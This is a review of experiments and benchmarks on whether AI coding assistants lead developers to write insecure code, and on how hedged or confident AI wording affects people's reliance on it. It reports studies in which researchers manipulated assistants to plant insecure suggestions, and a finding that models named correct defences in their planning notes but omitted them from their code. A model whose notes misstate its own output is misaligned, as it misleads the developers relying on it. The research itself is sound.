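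The researchers analysed the 138 working programs and gave each one point for every weakness it avoided, out of five. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.077). The difference between paid Gemini and no AI was significant on its own (p = 0.025), but not after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065).

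The average hides large differences between the weaknesses:

| Share of working programs with the weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in a user's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (misusing a logged-in user's browser to send commands) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
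| Poor checking of user input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The clearest improvement was in password storage. Jost and colleagues report no significance test for the individual weaknesses, but a chi-squared test on their figures, with both Gemini groups combined, gives a p-value of about 0.006. The difference would remain significant after correcting for five comparisons, although nobody had predicted it. Even so, one participant reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text, and another reported that it used outdated versions of bcrypt, a slow password-hashing function.

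More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. About five more years of experience (one standard deviation) raised the odds of avoiding a weakness by 23% according to the paper's main table, though its text also gives 43%. The correlation between years of experience and the score was 0.2, so experience explains only a small part of the differences between people. Some experienced participants said they had used their knowledge to check Gemini's code.

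Security experience did not have the same effect. Among users of paid Gemini, people who reported some experience averaged 2.00, and those who reported none averaged 2.68. Jost and colleagues suggest that the experienced users may have felt too safe. But "experience" could mean as little as a course or a hobby, and its effect across the three groups was not significant.

### What could explain the conflict

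Chance probably doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree, although small samples produce erratic results. In Perry and colleagues' combined regression, the odds of a secure answer with AI were 0.53 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.02). For paid Gemini, Jost and colleagues estimate 1.54 times the odds (interval 1.06 to 2.25). The intervals narrowly miss overlapping, and the two studies measure security in different ways. The results of the C experiments are easier to reconcile with either study.

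The newer model is probably part of the explanation for the Gemini users' results. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models from seven families on the same 119 tasks. In every family, the newest version produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest one tested. However, an old model does not always do harm, since Sandoval and colleagues used a weaker version of Codex than Perry and colleagues and found less harm. No one has repeated the Stanford tasks with people using a recent model.

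The three experiments with C tasks agree quite well, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in C. But on their C task, Codex often returned JavaScript or Go instead, and no participant copied its output directly, so their result is weak evidence about whether its C suggestions were safe. The students in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment did accept suggestions, and some of the bugs in those suggestions ended up in their code.

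A likely reason Perry and Jost got different results is how well their participants would have done without help. The programming language can't explain the difference, since both studies used Python. In the Gemini experiment, 40% of those working alone stored passwords insecurely, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the Stanford experiment, some participants searched the web and found the safe way to restrict file access. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with Codex searched less.

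Asare and Jost told participants to write secure code. Perry told participants they would solve "security-related programming problems", a weaker hint that still revealed the focus on security. Sandoval and colleagues told students their study was about the effect of AI on writing code, and still found little harm. The results therefore don't vary consistently with the instructions.

Developers who are told to think about security may also not pass that instruction on to the assistant. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched them program with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them included security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risks. When they had started working relative to the arrival of AI tools did not reliably predict how secure their code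 was, although 15 people are too few to contradict Jost and colleagues on experience.

Asare and Jost scored only programs that worked, whereas Perry's percentages include broken ones. Among the correct answers in Perry's Stanford experiment, those written without AI were still more often secure on all three tasks. For the encryption task, 7 of 22 solutions were secure with AI and 6 of 11 without. The counts were 2 of 15 and 3 of 5 for the directory task, and 8 of 17 and 6 of 9 for the database task.

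How a score weights each flaw could matter more. In Asare and colleagues' score, a memory leak counts as much as SQL injection, so a tool that introduces a serious flaw could offset it in the score by preventing minor ones. Jost and colleagues also weight all weaknesses equally, while Perry and colleagues judge the severity of the flaws in each answer.

Results can change even more depending on whether a scanner or a human reviewer checks the code. Asare and colleagues tried CodeQL, a program that searches code for known patterns of vulnerability, and it missed every flaw in their test samples. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study of Copilot in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of programs and human reviewers found it in 74%. All four experiments relied on people to check the code, so the choice between scanner and reviewer cannot explain why their results disagree,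 but it matters for the benchmarks below.

The most plausible explanation is that both the model and the task affect the results. An assistant's effect depends on whether its usual solution is more or less secure than what the developer would have written alone. These experiments can't separate the two factors, because each team used one model generation with its own set of tasks.

### Trust in Gemini and the role of explanations

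Jost and colleagues also asked participants to rate the security of their own solutions. The average rating was 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. These differences are small, and the paper reports no significance test for them. The groups with higher ratings also had higher security scores. In the Stanford experiment, by contrast, people with the assistant felt surer but did worse on most tasks.

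All three groups were too confident. Their programs avoided only about two of the five weaknesses on average, and around 95% were open to cross-site request forgery. Developers without an assistant rated themselves almost the same as those with one, so most of this overconfidence can't come from the AI.

Participants trusted Gemini more in general than they trusted it to write secure code. For secure code, trust averaged 4.20 out of 7 in the free group and 4.06 in the paid group, with no significant difference. But two participants said they trusted the paid version more, and one reasoned that "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?"

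When the researchers asked participants why they trusted Gemini's suggestions, 41 said they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources. Another 17 said the suggestions were mostly correct or had worked. Twelve cited Gemini's informative explanations, and one of them wrote that it had "explained the code properly" and added comments. When asked about difficulties with security, the same participant said that an explanation had not been convincing and that trusting wrong code was very risky for password hashing.

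These twelve answers are the closest that any of the four experiments comes to evidence about wording, but they are weak evidence. An explanation can be detailed and informative but worded hesitantly. Participants also gave their reasons after the task, and Jost and colleagues do not compare the security of these twelve people's code with that of the others. The researchers did not see the conversations with Gemini, so they could not check how confident its explanations sounded.

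Even a clear link between using AI and overconfidence could have several causes. A developer might feel surer because the code arrived quickly or passed her tests, because a large company built the model, or because the answer sounded certain.

The experiments also provide little evidence about overreliance, because the researchers mostly examined the finished programs and not each decision to accept a suggestion. A vulnerability in the final code might have come from the developer, as most did in Sandoval and colleagues' study. The researchers also had no control over which suggestions were flawed, whereas others have planted insecure suggestions, including in a 2026 study of password storage.

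### How often current models produce insecure code

Newer models make fewer security mistakes than Codex did, but the mistakes are still common. The reported rates vary a lot, mainly because researchers choose different tasks.

Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum gave models short tasks that each required completing a single function. The task descriptions never mentioned security, but each function could be written securely or insecurely. The researchers ran each program on ordinary inputs and then on an attack. In October 2026, they reported that the newest flagship models wrote working but insecure code in 13% to 28% of single attempts, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lowest and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro highest. OpenAI's rate had fallen by about 17 percentage points since GPT-4o, released in 2024.

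The models improved more on some types of weakness than on others. Almost every model still failed to remove line breaks from text before writing it to a log, which allows an attacker to forge log entries. Some newer models also reintroduced flaws that earlier versions had avoided, so an upgrade can make code safer on average but less secure in one respect.

The rates are much worse on larger tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real software and had six coding agents rewrite the affected parts, which ranged from single functions to large sections of a project. The instructions described only what the code should do. The agents, which ran on models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 16% to 25% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked for 89% of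 the tasks, but about 72% of that working code was vulnerable.

Every task in the benchmark contains a known trap, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so these results don't mean that most AI-generated code is vulnerable. Alibaba also had a stake in the work. Its Qwen team provided the computing power and some of the authors, and one of its models was used to help write the tests. That model was also one of the six tested, and it ranked in the middle.

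Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to each task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of the four models they retested, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 46%. The fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved by only 1.1 points. The reminder could therefore help developers who leave security out of their prompts, as all the developers Bappy and colleagues observed did at first. However, more than half of the tasks still ended without working, secure code.

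Companies that sell security tools publish similar figures. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026), a news item, describes tests of four models on 200 tasks. The underlying report is Checkmarx's *The Weather Report: Capability Without Security*. Checkmarx, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, paid for the research but says the research organization The Weather Report Inc. kept full control of the design and conclusions.

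The tests covered two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The models produced working code in 83% to 95% of cases. Lagonsin reports that 24% to 36% of all answers both worked and lacked the intended flaw, while Checkmarx's summary gives the same range as the share of working code that was secure. Either way, most of the working code was vulnerable on these tasks. Wu and colleagues found a similar result, which makes it less likely that Checkmarx's commercial interest explains this one.

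Veracode, another security company, reports higher pass rates. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) gives an average of 56% for summer 2026, with GPT-5.5 at 68%, and describes the average as almost unchanged over the series of tests. Models complete short functions that could contain one of four weaknesses, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result, according to the company's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). The flat average seems to conflict with Santos de Moura and colleagues' findings. Part of the reason may be that one of the four weaknesses is the logging flaw that nearly all models still produce. The average also covers many models, so it can stay flat while the best ones improve.

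Lagonsin also describes attempts in the Checkmarx report to get more secure code from the models. On tasks in real code repositories, a general instruction to follow good security practice helped by only 1 to 8 percentage points, less than Wu and colleagues' reminder. Having the model list possible attacks before it wrote code raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computation.

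In several cases the researchers examined closely, the model named the right defence in its planning notes but left it out of the code. A developer who read only the notes would have had good reason to think the code was secure.

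## Planted insecure suggestions and the effect of warnings

Some researchers modify an assistant to suggest a particular piece of insecure code, then check whether developers use it. Because the researchers chose the flaw, they know where the vulnerability came from and can count every acceptance as overreliance. They can also add a warning to see whether it changes what developers do.

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina (2025) had 76 freelance developers write code to store passwords. The developers worked online in one of four conditions. In three of the conditions, they had a chat assistant that looked like ChatGPT but that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5.

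### Why MD5 is unfit for passwords

A website should not store its users' actual passwords, because anyone who stole the database could log in as them. Instead, it should run each password through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length and is practically impossible to reverse, and store only that string. At each login, the website hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored string.

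An attacker who has stolen the hashes can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, so a faster hash function makes the attack faster. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters. At ten billion MD5 guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in 21 seconds. MD5 also always produces the same hash for the same password, so an attacker can test each guess against every user at once and look up common passwords in precomputed tables.

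Modern password hashing deals with both problems. It adds a salt, a random string unique to each user, to the password before hashing it. Two users with the same password then have different hashes, the old tables are useless, and the attacker has to start again for each user. A function such as bcrypt also repeats its calculation, typically at least 1,024 times. If this slowed the attacker to 10,000 guesses a second, the 21-second search would take about eight months per user. Argon2 also needs a lot of memory, which makes it expensive to test many guesses in parallel.

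In Python, the insecure and secure versions look much alike:

```python
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

```python
stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())
```

With either version, a developer who looks in the database will see a scrambled string.

The real ChatGPT rarely makes this mistake when a developer asks for security. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) describes asking ChatGPT to store a password securely in five separate conversations, and four of the five answers used bcrypt. Serafini and colleagues' experiment therefore tests how developers respond to a bad suggestion but doesn't measure how often they would receive one.

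### Developers who accepted MD5 despite a warning

The experiment tested security prompts, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password storage guidelines. The guidelines came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, and NIST, the US standards agency. All three measures made the developers more aware of security. But 32% of the developers who were warned that the AI's suggestion was insecure accepted a weak implementation. They thought it was secure, and many said they were confident in their choice.

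The 32% figure is uncertain because the groups were small. If the four groups were equal, each had 19 people, and 32% of 19 is about six. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 19 is about 15% to 54%.

The 32% figure also doesn't show the effect of a warning by itself. Some of the other 68% might have rejected MD5 without one, since many developers know it is outdated. Another experiment gives a rough idea of how often professionals accept planted code without a warning.

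### Planted code without a warning

Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked in cybersecurity. Each had three short Python tasks: encrypting social security numbers, finding students in a database, and looking up the internet address of a website. Ten developers had a tool that generated code from a written description, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a manipulated version of CodeGen, a small model that is now several generations old.

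The researchers planted four flaws, two of them in the encryption task. One was a key written into the program, which lets anyone who obtains the code decrypt the data. The other was a weak encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the data remain visible. The database task had the SQL injection flaw from the Stanford experiment, and the third task had a similar flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the computer.

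| Flaw | Generator: accepted planted code | Generator: flaw in final code | Completion: accepted planted code | Completion: flaw in final code | No tool: flaw in final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

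People with the generator accepted the planted code in 70% to 90% of cases. But on the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same kind of mistake. Most people who accepted the planted code on that task would probably have written something just as insecure without the tool, so the high acceptance rate is weak evidence of the tool's influence.

The encryption mode is much better evidence of influence. Eight of the ten people with the generator used the weak mode, compared with one of the nine who finished the task without a tool. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.005 for this difference, 0.01 for the fixed key, and 0.07 for command injection.

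Developers using code completion had less planted code to accept, so their lower acceptance doesn't mean that they judged suggestions more critically. Most of them began by searching the web and pasted in or retyped code they found there. When they pasted a complete example, the tool made no suggestion.

The generator displayed its code in a pop-up window, and developers accepted it at high rates without an explanation that called it secure. In all three groups, developers reported low confidence in their understanding of the code for encryption and for the internet address lookup. Those with the generator still found the lookup task very easy. Several only checked that the code produced the right output before submitting it.

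Oh and colleagues had also surveyed 238 people, nearly 90% of them students, about their trust in such tools. About 51% trusted code completion often or always, but only 12% trusted code generators that often. In the lab, developers accepted planted code more often from the generator, the type of tool survey respondents trusted less. The survey and lab study used different samples, so the comparison is loose, but it is another case in which trust ratings are a poor guide to acceptance.

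Security expertise offered little protection. None of the eight security specialists with an AI tool used a secure encryption key. Most of the specialists knew about the security issues in these tasks, though many were unfamiliar with the details of secure encryption. They said they had focused on making the program work in the time available, and one said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding".

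Without a warning, people using the generator accepted planted code far more often than the 32% in Serafini and colleagues' experiment, but people using code completion accepted it about as often (30% to 40%). The generator is more like Serafini and colleagues' chat assistant, and its higher rates would be expected if warnings help. However, the two experiments differed in their flaws, tools and participants, so the gap is not a reliable estimate of a warning's effect. The acceptance rates also don't show how developers would have treated correct code, and a warning that made them reject every suggestion would also have reduced acceptance of planted flaws.

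### Asking for secure code in advance

Researchers have also tried asking developers for secure code before they start, rather than warning them after the assistant has made a bad suggestion. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 80 freelance developers in early 2024. The developers had to complete the registration feature of a Java application, using ordinary assistants of their choice, mostly ChatGPT.

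The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 20. One group received the instruction "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", another was told to use an AI tool, a third received both instructions, and the last received neither. If participants submitted code that left passwords unprotected, the researchers asked them to try again and store the passwords securely.

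The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, with points for features such as hashing, a random salt and repeated calculation. MD5 without a salt earns 1 point. Properly used bcrypt earns 6, which the researchers treat as the industry standard. Only a function that needs a lot of memory, such as Argon2, can earn 7.

| Instruction before the task | Average score of first submission | Average score of final submission |
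|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

On first submissions, both groups given the one-sentence security instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it, and the effect was large. Telling people to use AI made no significant difference, with or without the security instruction.

In the group with no initial instructions, 15 of the 20 people left passwords unprotected at first, but after the second request that group had the highest average final score of any group. Most of these developers could write much better code than they had first submitted.

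In the group given both the AI and security instructions, participants who used AI scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = 0.014). Yardim and colleagues take this as evidence that AI helps when developers also have a security instruction. But participants chose whether to follow the AI instruction. Seven did not, and six of those seven also left passwords unprotected in their first submission, so they may have paid little attention to instructions in general. The gap was much smaller in the group with only the security instruction, where using AI was optional. Based on the individual scores, participants in that group who used AI averaged 4.2, and those who did not averaged 3.7.

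Four of the 13 people who followed both instructions still produced weak code. Three used unsalted SHA-256, which is also too fast for passwords, and one used MD5. All four had used ChatGPT.

Yardim and colleagues had also watched 21 computer science students do the task in a lab in 2023. Only eight produced a working solution, too few to compare the groups reliably. The average scores were 0 with no instructions, 2.4 with the AI instruction, 0.3 with the security instruction and 3.7 with both. The screen recordings are more informative because they show how good advice can go unused. One student copied everything ChatGPT suggested in an answer except the use of bcrypt. Two others received bcrypt code first but asked for an alternative that didn't need an extra library. ChatGPT gave both of them SHA-256, in one case without a salt.

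Developers can also put the security instruction in the assistant's settings so that they don't have to remember it. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, offers wording that includes using established libraries to handle passwords. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) tested a fixed paragraph of security requirements on two coding agents, which built 400 web applications. The paragraph reduced reported security problems by about a third. However, the agents also chose which outside libraries to install, and these can contain vulnerabilities that don't appear in the generated code. Such instructions improve the code the assistant writes but don't help developers recognize the flaws that remain.

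### A named flaw and a general hedge

A developer needs some sign that a particular piece of code is unsafe. A hedge such as "I'm not sure this is current practice" expresses doubt but doesn't identify a fault. A warning such as "This function uses MD5, which is too fast to protect passwords" identifies the fault and why it matters. The warning is also phrased assertively, since it expresses certainty that the code is bad. The developer can look up whether the warning is true and knows which line to change, whereas after a hedge she still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

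General doubt about a tool can still give a developer some protection. One participant in Oh and colleagues' experiment hesitated to copy the generator's code because he "wasn't too sure if the tool was reliable". He wrote his own code for two of the three tasks, so he avoided the weak encryption mode and the command injection flaw. But he put a fixed key in his own encryption code, and he accepted the planted SQL injection flaw on the database task. His doubts were mainly about whether the generated code would work, so they didn't lead him to the security flaws.

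The most detailed example of a warning that names the flaw is older than today's assistants. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) built warnings into a Python encryption library. If a program used the outdated RC4 algorithm, for example, the developer saw the message "You are using the weak encryption algorithm RC4". The warning also gave the file and line number, the risk to the data, secure replacement code, links to further information, and instructions for switching the warning off.

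The researchers tested this online with 53 experienced Python developers. Of those who saw a warning, 73% fixed their insecure code. The rest left it in place, even though the warning named the flaw, explained it and offered replacement code. Because the warning combined all three, the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. The developers had written the code themselves, so trust in an AI doesn't explain why some left it unchanged.

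Warnings like these require a way to detect the flaw. Gorski and colleagues' warnings appeared when a program called a function known to be weak, so false alarms were not a concern. Many vulnerabilities are harder to recognize. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, from Springer Nature Communities, describes how researchers gave language models a file with one harmless line that wrote a message to an error log. The models reported several possible vulnerabilities in it.

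False alarms can outnumber real ones. If 20 of 100 suggestions are flawed, and a checker flags 90% of the flawed ones and 25% of the rest, it produces 38 warnings, 20 of them false. A developer who has looked into several false alarms may ignore the next warning, even if it is about MD5. A standing notice that AI-generated code may contain errors is even less useful, because it appears beside both correct and flawed code.

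A hedge would probably stop fewer developers from using flawed code than a warning that names the flaw, because a hedge leaves them to find the flaw themselves. However, none of these experiments compared the two on the same code. One practical advantage of a hedge is that a model can give it without having identified the flaw.

### Why a flagged suggestion can still seem safe

In Serafini and colleagues' experiment, the developers who accepted weak code after a warning thought it was secure, so a lack of time alone does not explain why they accepted it. The more likely reason is that they already had mistaken beliefs about password storage.

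MD5 was once a common choice, and its reputation has lasted. A participant in an earlier password study, *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), said that "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure". This is harder to correct because it is partly right. A salt defeats the old lookup tables, but it doesn't slow down an attacker who is guessing a single user's password. Another developer, in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), had heard that MD5 was the most common method. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* describes a study of freelancers in which only 17 of 42 solutions were secure. The researchers blamed this partly on misplaced trust in "standards" such as MD5.

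A developer with such beliefs might dismiss a warning about MD5 as overcautious, or assume it applies only to unsalted MD5. Running the code won't reveal the mistake, because the login works and the stored passwords look unreadable.

Yardim and colleagues saw something similar when they asked 41 freelancers to revise code that left passwords unprotected. Six declined. Three of these were confident that the passwords were "encrypted", although their code only converted them to Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The researchers had asked them to store passwords securely but had not told them that Base64 was the problem, so they had little reason to change their minds. Of the 35 who revised their code, 19 reached the industry standard of 6 points, but ten scored 2 or less.

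Many of these freelancers were unaware of gaps in their knowledge. They rated their understanding of secure password storage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, yet about half showed misconceptions about it. For such developers, a useful warning would have to identify the flaw and explain why it makes the code unsafe. The warning "MD5 is insecure" contradicts what they believe without giving them a reason to reconsider, such as how quickly attackers can test guesses.

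Other developers know that the code is unsafe and use it anyway. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, one security specialist tried to replace the planted, fixed encryption key with a random one, but ran into errors, was short of time, and accepted the fixed key. This developer would have learned nothing new from a warning, but working replacement code might have solved the problem.

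## What happens when an answer begins with "I'm not sure"

The most direct test of hedges used medical questions, not code. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) showed participants an AI's answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and recorded how often participants submitted the same answer as the AI.

The 404 participants were U.S. workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In September 2023, each answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people could not answer from memory, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. They could follow the links in the AI's answer or search the web.

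The answers came from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search assistant. The researchers chose eight questions so that half of Copilot's answers were wrong. They warned participants that the AI's answers could be wrong even when they sounded convincing.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The AI's answers were identical apart from the opening words.

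For each participant, the researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to correctness. This let them compare how people treated the same answer with and without a hedge, and they didn't need a method of estimating a model's uncertainty.

### Agreement and accuracy in the four groups

Asterisks mark significant differences from the group that saw plain answers.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
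|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

The percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and questions, so they can differ from the raw shares.

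First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People without the AI were the most accurate, since half of the AI's answers were wrong.

When Kim and colleagues compared "I'm not sure" directly with "it's not clear", neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly. The only significant difference was in how willing people were to depend on the AI. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement, which was 84.7% for unhedged answers and 70.9% for hedged ones. With the first-person hedge, agreement was 79.5% for unhedged answers and 73.4% for hedged ones, and that difference was not significant.

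Readers may still interpret the two hedges differently. When the researchers asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to think that the question was hard or the sources conflicted. This difference could explain why only the first-person hedge made people less willing to depend on the AI. Some participants in both groups suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability. The hedges were actually random, which participants couldn't have known.

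### Effects on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also analysed the AI's right and wrong answers separately. This analysis was exploratory, so its results are less certain than the main ones. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% |
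| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw plain answers submitted the wrong answer 67% of the time. People without the AI did so 35% of the time, so some of those who agreed with the AI's wrong answers would have given them anyway.

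Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced overreliance by 8.4 points and increased underreliance by 3. The impersonal hedge reduced overreliance by 15.2 points but increased underreliance by 11.7, which is much closer to an equal drop in acceptance of right and wrong answers. With a first-person hedge, people still accepted wrong answers 48% of the time.

A random hedge can prompt people to check an answer, even though it doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. These searches could improve people's decisions, because a good search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one.

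### The puzzle in the accuracy figures

If the hedge on a particular answer helps people, they should do better on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. The first-person group was correct on 75.7% of hedged answers and 73.6% of unhedged ones, which is not a significant difference. Yet overall, this group did significantly better than the group with plain answers.

One possible explanation is that hedges on some answers made people more careful with all of them. The first-person group caught unhedged wrong answers 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw only plain answers. But the impersonal group did no better (32.8%). Neither hedged group spent significantly more time on the questions or searched the web significantly more often than the group with plain answers. One participant described the opposite reaction: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct".

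The groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the hedges. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of the 656 people who completed the study, following rules they had set in advance. One rule excluded people whose written answers were off-topic or copied. The hedged groups had an extra written question, about why the AI expressed uncertainty, and some of the excluded answers that the paper quotes respond to it. The researchers therefore had one more chance to remove careless participants from the hedged groups, which could have raised those groups' average accuracy. The groups with more written questions did end up smaller, although chance could easily produce the same pattern.

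Exclusions matter less for the comparison within a group, because the same people saw both hedged and unhedged answers. But that comparison misses any effect hedges have on how people treat the assistant overall.

Later papers describe the study in opposite ways, apparently because of these two comparisons. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, write that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, which fits the comparison within groups but not the study's main result. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) mentions a positive effect on accuracy, which fits the comparison between groups. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, write that hedging reduced reliance on wrong answers.

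Villavicencio and colleagues also ran a similar experiment. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and half the answers were again wrong. Three of the four groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as scores or highlighting instead of worded hedges. Participants' accuracy was 65.7% without this information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it, and the differences were not significant.

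Their results also show that information about uncertainty doesn't always lead people to check more. Participants who saw a score for each step of the model's reasoning followed the links in the answers less often than those who were shown no uncertainty information. They also searched the web on fewer questions (24.7% compared with 34.2%).

### How much depends on an AI that is wrong half the time

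Random hedges look better when the AI makes many errors, because there are more wrong answers to catch and fewer right ones to lose. Suppose the AI is right on a share *p* of questions. A hedge lowers people's accuracy by *r* points when the AI is right and raises it by *w* points when the AI is wrong. The overall change is then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *w* − *p* × *r*

For the first-person hedge, *w* is 8.4 and *r* is 3.0. For the impersonal hedge, they are 15.2 and 11.7.

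| Share of AI answers that are right | Effect of a first-person hedge | Effect of an impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |
| 80% | −0.7 points | −6.3 points |
| 90% | −1.9 points | −9.0 points |

By this calculation, a random first-person hedge lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. The threshold for the impersonal hedge is about 57%. These figures are rough because the estimates of *w* and *r* are uncertain and people might react differently to a more accurate AI.

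The comparison between groups is more favourable to hedging. Kim and colleagues found that when the AI was right, the hedged groups were no less accurate than the group given plain answers. If the first-person group's whole 9-point gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong, that group caught about 18 percentage points more of the wrong answers. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same improvement would raise overall accuracy by only about 2 points.

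People did best without AI only because this AI was so unreliable. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, those given plain answers would do better than those without AI once it was right about 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's low accuracy and poorly placed hedges may have affected their results. Hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers could work much better.

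### Confident, neutral and hedged explanations

In *Critical or Compliant?* (November 2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested the tone of a whole explanation instead of its opening words. They recruited 800 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw a picture and short description of one everyday situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether it was morally wrong. GPT-4 had written a step-by-step explanation for the verdict.

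The researchers varied both the verdict and the explanation. Half of the verdicts matched the majority human judgment. Some explanations were sound, while others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. GPT-4 then added words like "definitely" and "obvious" to make confident versions of the explanations, and words like "might" and "perhaps" to make hedged versions. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the AI to make similar judgments without human review.

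| Tone | Reported an error: verdict right / wrong | Agreement (1 to 7): verdict right / wrong | Trust (1 to 7): verdict right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% / 62.3% | 5.11 / 2.52 | 3.58 / 1.78 |
| Confident | 31.2% / 52.0% | 4.97 / 2.46 | 3.54 / 1.76 |
| Hedged | 36.4% / 61.5% | 5.16 / 2.42 | 3.60 / 1.67 |

People reported errors about as often when the tone was hedged as when it was neutral, but 7 to 10 points less often when it was confident. Trust and agreement barely changed with tone, so the numbers don't support the study's conclusion that confident tones "inflate reliance".

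The table's averages for error reports match the study's overall averages only if they include the sound explanations, for which reporting an error is a false alarm, so part of the drop in reports could be a drop in false alarms. Park and colleagues report that the confident tone lowered detection for every type of flaw, by up to 10 points, so people probably missed some real errors because of it. But without separate false-alarm figures for each tone, it's unclear whether people became worse at telling sound explanations from flawed ones or just less inclined to report an error.

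The evidence for an effect is also moderate. If about a third of participants saw each tone, a simple test comparing the confident and neutral versions gives a p-value of about 0.04.

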